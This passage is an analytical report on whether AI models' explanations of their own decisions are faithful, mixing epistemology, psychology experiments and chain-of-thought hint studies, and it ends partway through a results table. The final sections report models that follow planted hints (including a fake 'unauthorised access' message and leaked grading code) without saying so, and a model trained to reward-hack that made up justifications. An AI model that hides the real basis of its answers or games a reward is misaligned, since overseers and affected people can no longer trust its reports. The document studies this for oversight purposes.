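# Occasional accuracy and reliable faithfulness in AI models' explanations of themselves

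## What it means for an explanation to be accurate, grounded and reliable

If someone asks a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude why it gave an answer, the underlying language model will generate a reason, which researchers call a self-explanation. Self-explanations are attractive because the alternative is to examine the billions of numerical operations that produced the answer, and nobody can read a reason off those at a glance. For several years researchers have tested whether self-explanations describe what actually caused the output, and sometimes they do. But even if a model's explanation is right once, or often, it may not be obvious that the next one deserves trust.

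Suppose a bank uses a language model to screen loan applications, and the model rejects an applicant, giving low income as the reason. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) notes that in most jurisdictions the applicant has a right to be told why, and that the authority that supervises the bank has an interest in whether the stated reason is the one that led to the rejection.

Suppose a model rejects a loan application and gives low income as the reason. The explanation is plausible because low income is an ordinary ground for refusing a loan, and a loan officer would accept it. It is accurate if income drove the rejection, which depends on the true basis of the decision, meaning the inputs and internal steps that actually caused it. It is grounded only if that true basis also caused the model to give this explanation, through a causal link inside the model. If the model writes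 "low income" under every rejection, perhaps because rejection letters in its training text tend to say that, the explanation could still be true of this applicant, but only by coincidence. Reliability depends on whether the model's explanations are also right for other applicants, including any it rejected for a reason the bank would not want to put in a letter.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave seven models pairs of applications that differed in one attribute. In one pair, a single sentence about the applicant's religion changed the decision of Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic. The model's explanations for that pair cited the debt-to-income ratio, which was identical in both versions, and never cited religion. The model treated the ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. Across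 2,500 applications, it approved minority-religion applicants 3.7 percentage points more often, and where the decision flipped, it cited religion in only 12.4% of responses. A net shift of that size probably left most decisions unchanged. For many applicants, then, the debt ratio may well have been the true basis for the decision, and an explanation that cited it would have been accurate, though it would have read just like the inaccurate ones.

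### Where self-explanations come from

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The system picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The model generates explanations the same way it generates all other text.

A model can explain its answer before or after giving it. A chain of thought is reasoning text that the model writes on the way to its answer. Each token becomes input to the tokens after it, so the written steps can help produce the answer. A post-hoc explanation comes after the answer, usually because someone asked for it. It cannot influence that answer and can only describe, well or badly, what has already happened.

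A model's written reasoning can come before its answer without influencing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, illustrate this with a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 cm. A model works out step by step that the third side is 13 cm and the perimeter 30 cm. If the prompt includes a false hint that the three sides add up to 32 cm, the model may copy 32 into its last step and never mention the hint. The chain still looks like a derivation, but the answer came from the hint. They acknowledge an opposing view, that on hard problems a model needs its written steps to get to the answer at all, and they accept that faithfulness should be judged task by task.

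Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, makes a broader argument about explanations written after the fact. When a user asks a model to explain an output, producing the explanation is "simply another execution of the language model": the system predicts a plausible continuation, token by token, as it did for the answer. A real account of the mechanism would have to draw on the training data, the model's parameters or its activations (the numbers inside the network while it processed the input). If the second run has no access to these, it cannot report them. Sarkar argues that asking for the answer and explanation in one prompt does not solve the problem, because the explanation still has no link to the mechanism. Sarkar proposes calling such statements "exoplanations", since they come from outside the process they claim to describe. A cautionary example is the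 New York lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, after trying to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT and being told they were real.

The argument depends on whether its "if" holds. A transformer, the network design behind today's language models, stores numbers for each token and uses them to process later tokens. When a user asks for an explanation in the same conversation, the numbers stored during the earlier computation are still available. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use them. Four models answered simple factual questions, given a short document, and then reported whether the answer had come from the document or from their own knowledge. Between the answer and the report, the experimenters replaced the stored state of the question and answer with the state from another run, which had the same question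 and answer wording but a different document. In every run that qualified for the test, the report followed the transplanted state. Swapping or deleting the document itself changed none of the reports.

So a later run can use what the earlier one left behind, and Sarkar's "cannot" is too strong. The setting was narrow (one-sentence documents, one wording of the question about sources), and the experimenters do not claim their result shows that such reports are reliable in general. A weaker version of Sarkar's point still holds: nothing in the procedure forces a post-hoc explanation to draw on the computation that produced the answer, and the explanation will be fluent either way.

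### Plausibility, faithfulness and degrees of it

The standard vocabulary predates current chatbots. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separated plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg thought it dangerous to conflate the two. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because it carries legal weight and gives the judge no reason to doubt it.

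Asking people whether an explanation seems good doesn't test whether it is faithful, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject testing whether users make better decisions with explanations than without. They imagine a system that highlights words in a text to show what it relied on, but actually highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because they could tell from the highlights whether to trust the answer, even though the highlights would always be false as claims about the model's reasoning.

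Jacovi and Goldberg also proposed that researchers stop treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Researchers at the time kept finding counterexamples to show that one explanation method or another was unfaithful, and Jacovi and Goldberg expected this to continue indefinitely. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information, which means it will misrepresent that reasoning for some inputs. They wanted researchers to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended use.

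The conclusion seems right, although the argument proves less than it may appear to. An explanation that loses information is incomplete, but it can still be true. "Income was too low" leaves out nearly everything that happened in the network, but it may still name the factor that decided the case. Barez and colleagues allow for this when they ask for an idealised causal model of the computation rather than a transcript of it. The better reason to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree is practical. A bank needs to know how often the stated reasons are wrong and for which applicants, and it can't learn either from a verdict of "unfaithful" based on one bad example.

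### When trust is warranted

To decide what to do with an explanation, a person needs to know more than how faithful it is. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2021) argues that trust exists only where the person has something to lose, as a loan officer who relies on a credit score does if the borrower defaults. Trust also has to be trust in some specific behaviour that the user expects the system to keep up, which the paper calls a contract. A person may trust a model to score applicants correctly but not to ignore their race.

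On this account, trust is warranted when the system's ability to keep the contract causes it. In principle, one could test this by making the model worse and seeing whether the user's trust falls. Trust based on a polished interface fails this test because it would stay the same if the model deteriorated. A user who judges by the interface will still often be right, since developers with large budgets tend to produce both good interfaces and good models.

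Warranted trust can be intrinsic or extrinsic. Intrinsic trust comes from understanding how the system really reaches its decisions and finding that this matches one's idea of how such decisions should be made. A patient might trust a doctor in this way because the doctor backs up a claim by citing respectable studies. Extrinsic trust comes from a track record, such as a doctor's years of correct diagnoses. It is warranted only if the cases in the record resemble the ones in which the user will later rely on the system.

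A model's explanation of its own decision can support intrinsic trust only if it is faithful, because intrinsic trust requires the user to grasp the model's true reasoning. Suppose a loan officer reads that the model weighed income against the size of the loan, finds this sensible and relies on the decision. The officer has grasped the true reasoning only if the model did reason that way, which the explanation alone can't establish. Support has to come from elsewhere, either from a record of explanations that turned out right or from an inspection of what happened inside the network. The contract in question then covers the explanations rather than the loan decisions, and requires that the reason the model gives is the one it used.

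### Two meanings of "faithful"

Authors disagree about what an explanation must do to count as "faithful". *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) uses the word for accuracy alone, treats grounding as a separate requirement, and reserves "introspection" for self-reports that meet both. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) also separates accuracy from grounding. For example, a model may correctly describe itself as a transformer because it learned that sentence in training, without examining its own architecture.

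Barez and colleagues include a causal requirement in their definition of faithfulness. They call a chain of thought faithful if its steps matter to the answer, the answer depends on them, no critical cause is missing, and the reasoning is sound. The last condition fits poorly with the others, because they concede that a model can itself reason badly, and a faithful account would then have to include the bad reasoning. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness in the sense that a chain agrees with the correct steps from the stronger sense that changing a step changes the answer accordingly. Agreement alone cannot show whether the model reasoned step by step or made up the explanation afterwards.

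Two papers can therefore agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it is faithful. From here on, this report uses "faithful" in the weaker sense, to mean accurate about the true basis, and treats grounding as a separate property unless a source includes it in its definition of faithfulness.

An explanation tracks the true basis across cases if it changes when the basis changes, and only then. The bank's model would have to name religion when religion decided the case and income when income did, and its stated reason should not change because an address was reformatted. A source of explanations is reliably faithful if it tracks the true basis across a stated range of cases with a known, low error rate. Trust in the source is warranted when that reliability justifies it, regardless of how convincing the explanations sound.

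Faithfulness cannot be observed directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that still uses Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, points out that every test of faithfulness relies on a proxy with its own assumptions, and that the results vary across tasks and models.

### Three answers

One view is that accuracy is never enough to justify trusting an explanation. If nothing ties an explanation to its cause, there is no reason to expect it to stay accurate when circumstances change. Sarkar's position implies this, and Barez and colleagues hold a milder form of it: a chain of thought can be useful, but it should not be treated as an explanation until someone has verified it causally. They think the field is careless about this, estimating that 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought make methods or safety arguments depend on the chain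 truly describing the model's computation.

Another answer is that reliability means only a good enough track record. Patients rely on doctors whose reasoning they could not follow, and a bank might reasonably think it needed no further evidence if its model had given the right reason in thousands of suitable cases. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a similar standard, under which an explanation counts as faithful if reading it helps someone predict the model's answers to similar questions. The difficulty is deciding which cases are suitable. An excellent record on applications that never mention religion would not show what the model does when religion comes up.

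The remaining answer is that people don't need to trust explanations if they check them. Checking would also weaken the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's complaint that explanations right 90% of the time leave users unsure which ones to believe. Some explanations imply an obvious test. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) had models choose among candidates and say what was missing from the profile of one they had ruled out. Rastogi then added a sentence supplying the missing fact and asked again. In one group of three models, the added fact moved the choice towards the rejected candidate more than an irrelevant sentence did, with an odds ratio of 3.57. A second group showed no significant effect, though the test may have been too small to find one. A bank could similarly test an explanation that cites low income by raising the income on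 the form and running the application again.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), who accept Sarkar's argument, suggest in *From Plausible to Actionable* that people treat self-explanations as arguments to evaluate on their merits, much as a doctor might weigh the evidence for and against a diagnosis. They also write that no one can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. These positions are in tension because evaluating an explanation on its merits may not reveal whether it is faithful. A loan officer can confirm that the applicant's debt ratio is high and that the bank's rules allow a refusal on that ground, and still not find out that the decision depended on a sentence about religion.

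## How an explanation can be right without depending on the cause it names

Philosophers have long distinguished knowing something from merely being right about it, and their examples apply to a model's explanations with little change. In Plato's *Meno* (in a translation of 1924), Socrates compares a guide who knows the road to Larisa with one who has never been there but has a correct opinion about which road it is. He concludes that a traveller will do equally well with either. Meno then wonders why anyone prizes knowledge above true opinion. Socrates compares true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, which in legend ran away unless someone fastened them. True opinions do as much good as knowledge while a person has them, but a person easily loses them until "causal reasoning" ties them down.

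*Knowing what knowing is* (Cambridge University Press, 2018) retells a shorter case that Bertrand Russell gave in 1948. Someone sees a clock that reads 9:12 and correctly believes that it is 9:12. But the clock has stopped, and the person happened to look at the one moment of the morning when it was right.

In 1963 the American philosopher Edmund Gettier showed that good evidence does not rule out this kind of luck. In one of his cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket, so Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His belief was true and he had good reason for it, but few people would say that he knew. A loan officer could also have good evidence for a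 belief that is true by luck. Suppose the model's last fifty explanations proved correct, so the officer believes it when it now gives low income as its reason. Income did decide the case, but the model would have written "low income" whatever had decided it.

Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that a person who knows something has a belief that tracks the truth. The person would not believe it if it were false, which philosophers call sensitivity, and would still believe it if it were true in slightly different circumstances, which they call adherence. The stopped clock fails on sensitivity because someone who looked at it at 9:20 would still have believed it was 9:12. An explanation that names income is sensitive if the model would not have named income had something else decided the case. It meets the adherence condition if the model would still have named income had the application differed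 slightly and income still been decisive. A model that writes "low income" under every rejection satisfies adherence but not sensitivity.

Williams (2017), in *Still Stuck on the Backward Clock*, argues that even these conditions are too weak. The example is a clock that runs backwards from 5:00 to 4:00 between four and five o'clock. Someone who glances at it at exactly 4:30 reads the correct time. Their belief is sensitive, since at 4:31 the clock would have shown 4:29, but it is correct only by luck, because the clock is wrong at every other moment of that hour. I think we should therefore apply the tracking conditions to the source of an explanation over many cases, since a single explanation can meet them by accident.

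### Two explainers with the same accuracy

Suppose a bank knows the true basis of 100 loan decisions. Income decided 80 of them and the applicant's postcode decided 20. Explainer A always names income. Explainer B names income in 64 of the 80 income cases and postcode in 16 of the 20 postcode cases.

| | Income decided (80 cases) | Postcode decided (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| A says income | 80 | 20 |
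| A says postcode | 0 | 0 |
| B says income | 64 | 4 |
| B says postcode | 16 | 16 |

Both explainers are right 80 times out of 100. They differ on another measure, the rate at which each names postcode when postcode was the cause minus the rate at which it names postcode when postcode was not the cause. This is 0/20 − 0/80 = 0 for A and 16/20 − 16/80 = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for B. Medical statisticians use the same quantity, called Youden's index, to score diagnostic tests. It is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for one whose results are unrelated to the disease.

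The difference measures how much the explanation changes when the cause changes. Accuracy does not isolate this, because it also depends on how common each cause is. If the bank's next 100 decisions split evenly between income and postcode, and the explainers behave as before, B will still be right 80 times, but A will be right only 50 times because its earlier 80% depended on the bank's mix of applicants.

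The loan officer also learns more from B's explanations than from A's. Before reading any, the officer knows that about 20% of decisions depend on postcode. When A gives income as the reason, the chance that the decision depended on postcode is still 20%. When B gives income as the reason, that chance falls to 4 in 68, or about 6%, and when B gives postcode, it rises to 16 in 32. B is therefore wrong half the time when it gives postcode, but an auditor looking for the postcode decisions would find 16 of the 20 by opening those 32 files. A's explanations wouldn't help the auditor choose files.

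A difference of 0.6 still doesn't show that B's explanations are grounded. Postcode may mostly decide cases where the applicant's income is comfortable. Anyone who read the forms could then guess that postcode was the reason whenever the income looked high enough, and B may be doing just that. To find out, the bank would have to compare B with an outsider who sees the same forms and decisions but not what happened inside the model.

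### Common-sense theories of what causes what

Psychologists made this comparison with people decades before it was possible with language models. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that when people say what caused a judgment, they may be reporting what would plausibly cause a judgment of that kind rather than remembering how they reached it. Such reports are sometimes right, which Nisbett and Wilson attributed to the "incidentally correct" use of common-sense causal theories.

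In one study, 52 passers-by in a shop examined four pairs of nylon stockings and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewer asked whether it had mattered, nearly everyone said no.

In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later named the first detergent that came to mind. Across eight such cues, memorising the related pair raised the frequency of the target answer, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. The students almost never mentioned the word pairs when explaining their answers, although nearly all of them could recall the pairs. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. Because the target answer was half as common without the cue,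 about half of the students who gave it after memorising the related pair would probably have given it anyway. For one of them, "My mother uses Tide" may well have been the correct explanation, but a student whom the cue had influenced could have said the same thing.

The comparison with outsiders comes from an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows. Subjects read a long file on a woman applying for a job as a crisis counsellor. The experimenters varied five facts about her, including whether she was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Subjects rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, then said how each fact had influenced each rating. Observers who had not read the file answered the same questions from one-line descriptions, such as "Suppose you knew that someone was quite physically attractive."

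| Rating | Subjects' reports and true effects | Subjects' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Subjects were very accurate about their intelligence ratings, but observers were just as accurate (a correlation of 0.98), presumably because everyone knows that good grades make a person seem intelligent. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report shows awareness of a cause only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

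The mistakes that subjects and observers shared about liking are better evidence than their match on intelligence. Subjects were wrong in nearly the same way as people who had never seen the file, which is hard to explain if only the subjects were looking inward. The match on intelligence doesn't prove much by itself, because the answers would also agree if subjects could see exactly what had influenced them and observers were good guessers.

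Smith and Miller objected in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their position in a way that no evidence could refute, and that several of the studies used the wrong statistical tests. When they reanalyzed the Nisbett and Bellows data, they found clear evidence that subjects did have access to their mental processes. The published correlations do look fragile. For each rating, the correlation compares group averages across five facts, so it rests on only five points and is weak evidence about whether any one subject knew what had influenced her.

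*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises the philosophical objection that the position of the stockings was a cause of the decision process but not part of it, so failing to report it is not a failure of introspection. Sylvia, a shopper in Bortolotti's *Stranger than Fiction* (2017), illustrates how this might work. She picks the rightmost pair because it looks brightest to her, and says so. Her explanation is accurate even if the pair looked brighter because of its position. Roberto gives the same explanation, but position influenced him directly and brightness played no part. Bortolotti calls Roberto's explanation confabulation, which she defines by lack of grounding rather than falsehood, because a person without the relevant evidence may still say something true by accident.

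The loan decisions that cited the debt ratio and never mentioned religion could fit either description. Perhaps the sentence about religion changed how heavily the model weighed the ratio, and the ratio then determined the decision, in which case the explanation was true but incomplete. The model's introspection may have been accurate, but the bank wanted to know why two applicants with the same ratio got different answers, and the explanation doesn't show that.

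The best evidence against Nisbett and Wilson's general pessimism comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes that varied in nine attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers also inferred the weights from the choices. For the average person, the reported and inferred weights correlated at 0.80. Observers then saw all of one person's choices and estimated that person's weights, with a bonus for accuracy. The correlation for their estimates was about 0.63. With films instead of homes, the correlations were 0.57 for the people who chose and about 0.32 for observers.

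So people seem to know something about their own choices that an attentive, motivated outsider cannot work out. The people choosing had some advantages in this experiment. They knew from the start to pay attention to how they chose, and roughly half of those choosing homes relied on one attribute, which is easy to report (without them the average correlation was still 0.75). The attributes were also in plain view and were the sort people expect to matter. I don't think the results contradict the stocking study, where nobody would have thought of the influence. The observers' 0.63 also shows how accurate an explanation can be when the explainer has no inside information.

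### Inference from the visible text

A language model can also explain its output by reading it, as an outsider would. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, studied this using sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly each token is chosen. At a low temperature, the system nearly always picks the most probable token, and raising the temperature makes it pick improbable ones more often. The operator sets the temperature for each conversation, and the model has no direct access to it.

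Comșa and Shanahan had versions of Google's Gemini write a short sentence about elephants and judge from it whether the temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, the model wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, and answered LOW because the sentence was simple and factual. At a high temperature, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents", and answered HIGH because the imagery was unconventional. Both answers were correct. Comșa and Shanahan were clarifying a concept and did not measure how often the model judges correctly, but they note that it was sometimes wrong.

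They count the correct answers as introspection in a "lightweight" sense, which requires an accurate report about an internal state and a causal process linking that state to the report. Here, the temperature affected the sentence, which in turn affected the verdict. They contrast this with a case in which Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and said its creative process included reading the poem aloud several times, which it had no way of doing. They think the model was imitating the way people describe writing poems.

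In the temperature case, the causal link passes through text that anyone can read. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) compare this to a person who wakes up, reads a thermometer that someone else used on them overnight, and announces that they have a fever. The announcement is correct and the fever caused it, but few people would call it introspection. The researchers propose a stricter standard, privileged self-access, under which a model introspects only if its way of finding out about its internal states is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. A model that meets this standard can still make mistakes, since it only has to be more reliable than an outsider.

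Researchers ran two experiments on four models from OpenAI and Google. In one, they asked for a factual sentence, a "crazy" sentence or simply a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models also had to say whether their temperature was HIGH or LOW. Every model nearly always answered HIGH after writing a crazy sentence and LOW after a factual one, whatever the actual temperature. The models had judged how odd the sentence was. Oddness is a clue to temperature only when nothing else explains it, and here the request explained it.

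The other experiment was a cross-model control. In one condition, a model wrote a sentence and immediately judged the temperature used to generate it. In the other, a model saw a sentence and the request that had produced it, and judged the temperature of whichever model had written it. Models were no better at judging their own temperature than that of other models. This is strong evidence that they had no privileged access to their temperature. It is weaker evidence about privileged access to anything else, because accuracy was no better than chance in either condition, and because temperature is applied after the network has computed its probabilities, so the network may contain no information about it. The inputs that decide a loan application, by contrast, do pass through the network. Song and colleagues also cite earlier work that found some privileged access in larger models after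 extra training.

Even if a model explains its behavior only as accurately as an outside model does, its explanation may still depend on the cause it names. If the cause is obvious from the text, both models will name it, and comparing their answers won't show whether they reached it in different ways. The comparison is informative when the text is misleading or gives no sign of the cause. A tie does show that a user could have got equally good information by asking another model.

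### Facts learned in training and fixed answers

A model can learn in training what its reasons usually are, just as it can learn that it is a transformer. Suppose the bank's developers train the model on documentation saying that it gives most weight to income. If that is generally true, the model will often be right when it repeats the claim, even if nothing about the present application led it to say so. If the developers later retrain the model so that postcode matters more, but don't update the documentation, the explanations may stay the same.

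Nisbett and Wilson noticed that clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, unlike most people in the studies they reviewed, could say with some accuracy how they had weighed the evidence in their judgments. But these professions teach explicit rules for weighing evidence. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that a stockbroker could have stated the weights before looking at any stocks, and they did not want to call this "prospective introspection". They recommended asking people beforehand for their own weights or those of a typical colleague, and counting only the accuracy that the later report adds beyond those answers. A bank could do the same by asking the model to predict its reasons before it sees the application.

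Comșa and Shanahan avoid this problem by choosing temperature, a setting that a model cannot memorise because it varies from one conversation to the next. What Gemini had learned did not help it, since it usually denied having a temperature when they simply asked for an estimate.

An explainer that always gives the same answer needs even less knowledge. Explainer A always names income, and it is right 80% of the time because income decides 80% of cases. Nisbett, Eugene Borgida and Amos Tversky found much the same behavior in people. Sixty students guessed how the average student would act in three experiments, and the researchers told some of them how one particular participant had acted. This information greatly affected the guesses for some experiments and had no effect for others, but the students reported relying on it moderately every time.

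Varying the answer does not make it depend on the cause if the variation is unrelated to the case. An explainer that picks reasons at random, income 80% of the time and postcode 20%, would be right in about 68 of the 100 loan cases (64 income and 4 postcode). Its reasons would occur in the right proportions, but the difference that separates A from B would still be zero on average.

### Whether the route matters if the answer is right

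Someone who cares only about the practical result might say it doesn't matter whether an explanation depends on the cause it names. If a model tells a loan applicant that their income was too low, and it was, the applicant can apply again with a higher income and get the loan, even if the model would have told every applicant the same thing.

I think the objection is correct for that applicant, but it leaves out the others. Common-sense guesses tend to fail when the cause is unexpected, which is often why someone wanted an explanation. Explainer A's 20 mistakes cover all the postcode decisions, which are probably the ones a regulator would ask about.

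Reasonable evidence supports the first half of this reply. In the experiment with the counsellor's file, subjects and observers were accurate only about the rating for which there was a good common-sense theory. Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. People had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. Many solved the problem only after Maier casually set one of the cords swinging, which suggested making a pendulum. Some of them had first seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found to be useless. All of these people credited the useless hint, which looks more like the solution, and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

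Nisbett and Wilson picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so we can infer little from their error rates about everyday explanations, though they report that their own predictions about what would influence people were mostly wrong too. Morris and colleagues found that people can do much better when the influences are ordinary and visible. All of this evidence comes from studies of people, and language models may not fail in the same ways.

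*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) gave six models three short exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each to its author, aged 17, 28 or 45. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer. DeepSeek V4 identified it correctly in 4 of 42 attempts and usually gave it to the 28-year-old, which fits a common-sense theory that formal writers are older. But Claude Fable 5 identified it correctly in 33 of 36 attempts, so not every model was misled by the theory, and three texts are too few to show how often models in general are.

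Lee then told the models the true ages and asked what had led to their guesses. DeepSeek V4 used "stereotype" or a variant in 68 of 114 explanations. Because these explanations were articulate while the model's guesses were poor, Lee infers that self-explanations are plausible text and not a readout of the process behind the judgment. Lee may be right, but poor guesses don't make the explanations wrong. Stereotyping is a likely cause of the errors, and the model may have named it correctly. But the model had also just seen the right answers next to its own mistakes, so any reader of the same material could have reached the same diagnosis. The study didn't compare the model's explanations with an outside observer's.

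The second half of the reply, that people often want explanations because the cause was unexpected, has less evidence to support it. None of these studies measured when or why people ask for explanations. How much it matters how an explanation was produced depends partly on who is asking. A bank that has to give every rejected applicant a reason will mostly be explaining ordinary rejections, for which a common-sense guess may be good enough. An auditor looking for discrimination needs explanations that identify causes such a guess may miss.

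The reply is also a partial concession to the objection, because it gives a reason to care about the route only when some routes lead to errors in cases that matter. If a model reached its explanations by common sense and they were still right about the postcode decisions, the unusual applicants and next year's applications, the bank would seem to have nothing left to complain about. Reliabilists, who hold that reliability is what justifies a belief, would say that it had no complaint. In practice, the bank rarely knows the true basis of its model's decisions, so it can't fill in a table like the one for A and B without first arranging cases in which the cause is known.

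## Planting a known cause in the prompt and checking whether the model mentions it

Researchers usually create such cases by supplying the cause themselves. They add a hint to a question, such as a sentence saying that a professor favours option C, and see whether the model's answer changes to C. If it does, they know fairly well what changed it, and they can check whether the model mentions the hint in its explanation. The method goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023). According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts for a set of hard reasoning tasks, for instance by attributing an answer to an authority figure. The features influenced the models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their chains of thought.

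### What the test counts

Young's own experiment follows the standard steps. It used 498 multiple-choice questions with four options each, 300 from MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and 198 from GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). Each model answered every question without a hint, then answered it again with a hint pointing to a wrong option that Young had picked at random. Young kept a case only if the model changed its answer and the new answer was the hinted one. Another language model then read the chain of thought and judged whether it credited the hint. This gives a disclosure rate:

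disclosure rate = (cases where the model switched to the hinted option and credited the hint) ÷ (all cases where it switched to the hinted option)

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) gives a typical example of this failure. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, answered E to an algebra problem. Given the same problem with a hint pointing to the correct option, B, it wrote a coherent derivation of B and never mentioned the hint. A reader who saw only the second response would have no reason to doubt it.

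Models don't always give the same answer twice, though, so Llama might have switched to B on a second attempt even without the hint. Suppose a model changes its answer on 6% of questions when someone simply asks again, and the new answers spread evenly over the other three options. About 2% of its answers will then switch to the hinted option by chance. If 30% switch to that option when the hint is present, about one switch in fifteen had nothing to do with the hint, and the model would be right not to cite it as the reason. The problem is worse when the hint points to the correct option, because a second attempt is more likely to land there than on any particular wrong one.

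The disclosure rate estimates how often a model mentions a cause that actually affected its answer. In the bank example, this would be how often an explainer names postcode when postcode decided the case. The rate doesn't measure how often the model cites a hint that made no difference, and without that figure nobody can tell whether the explanations depend on the real cause.

The missing figure could come from questions where the hint points to the option the model had already chosen. Suppose a model switches to the hinted option on 300 questions and credits the hint in 225 of them. On another 300 questions, the hint agrees with the model's original answer, and the model credits the hint in 225 of those too. Its disclosure rate is 75%, but whether it credits the hint is unrelated to whether the hint changed its answer. Cases where the hint matches the original answer are harder to score,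 because a model can rely on a hint even when it would have reached the same answer without it. Young classified only the cases where the answer had switched.

### How often models disclose a hint

The best-known results come from Anthropic, where Yanda Chen and colleagues ran the test in April 2025 on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. Both are reasoning models, trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. The researchers used six kinds of hint. Four were fairly innocent: a professor's opinion, the model's own supposed earlier answer, a visual pattern marking one option, and metadata containing the answer. Two were more troubling: a leaked piece of the grading code, and a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system and that the answer was A.

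On average, Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used it, and R1 in 39%. For the class of hints that included the unauthorised access message, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The chains of thought that left the hint out were substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not seem to explain the omissions. The models also tended to mention the hint less often on harder questions.

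Anthropic then trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet in settings where the hint pointed to a wrong answer and choosing that answer earned the reward, a simple form of reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended). The model learned to exploit the hint on more than 99% of prompts, but in more than half of the settings it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Often it made up a justification instead. Anthropic gives the example of a medical question about which of four things raises the risk of cancer, where the hint points to fish. The model writes at length about why fish is correct and drops the right answer without explaining the change.

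Chen and colleagues also tried to raise disclosure through training. They reasoned that a model would rely more on its chain of thought for harder problems, and so be more likely to write down whatever it was using. So they rewarded Claude for correct final answers to difficult maths and coding problems. Disclosure rose at first, by a relative 63% on MMLU and 41% on GPQA, then levelled off at rates of 28% and 20% despite further training. That is a poor result for training that rewards correct answers but not disclosure itself.

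Anthropic acknowledges that quizzes don't normally include hints and that most real work is unlike a quiz. The questions were also easy enough that the models could answer them without a chain of thought. When a task requires a chain of thought, a model may be unable to leave its real reasoning out of it, so these rates might not hold for harder tasks.

### What counts as a mention

Young ran the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models and found much higher rates of acknowledgment. In the 10,276 cases where a written hint had changed the answer, the models credited it 69.7% of the time. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of this variation, and two models with 32 billion parameters each differed by about 25 percentage points.

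DeepSeek R1 was in both experiments, and its rate of acknowledging hints rose from 39% in the first to 74.8% in the second. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit in the second experiment (the unauthorised access hint included an instruction to use the information), that DeepSeek may have updated the model, and that the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement.

The results depend heavily on how the explanations are judged. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) scored the same 10,276 cases in different ways. One method searched for telltale phrases such as "the professor said" and passed the remaining cases to a panel of three language models. The other asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the answer depended on the hint.

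| Hint | Phrase search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
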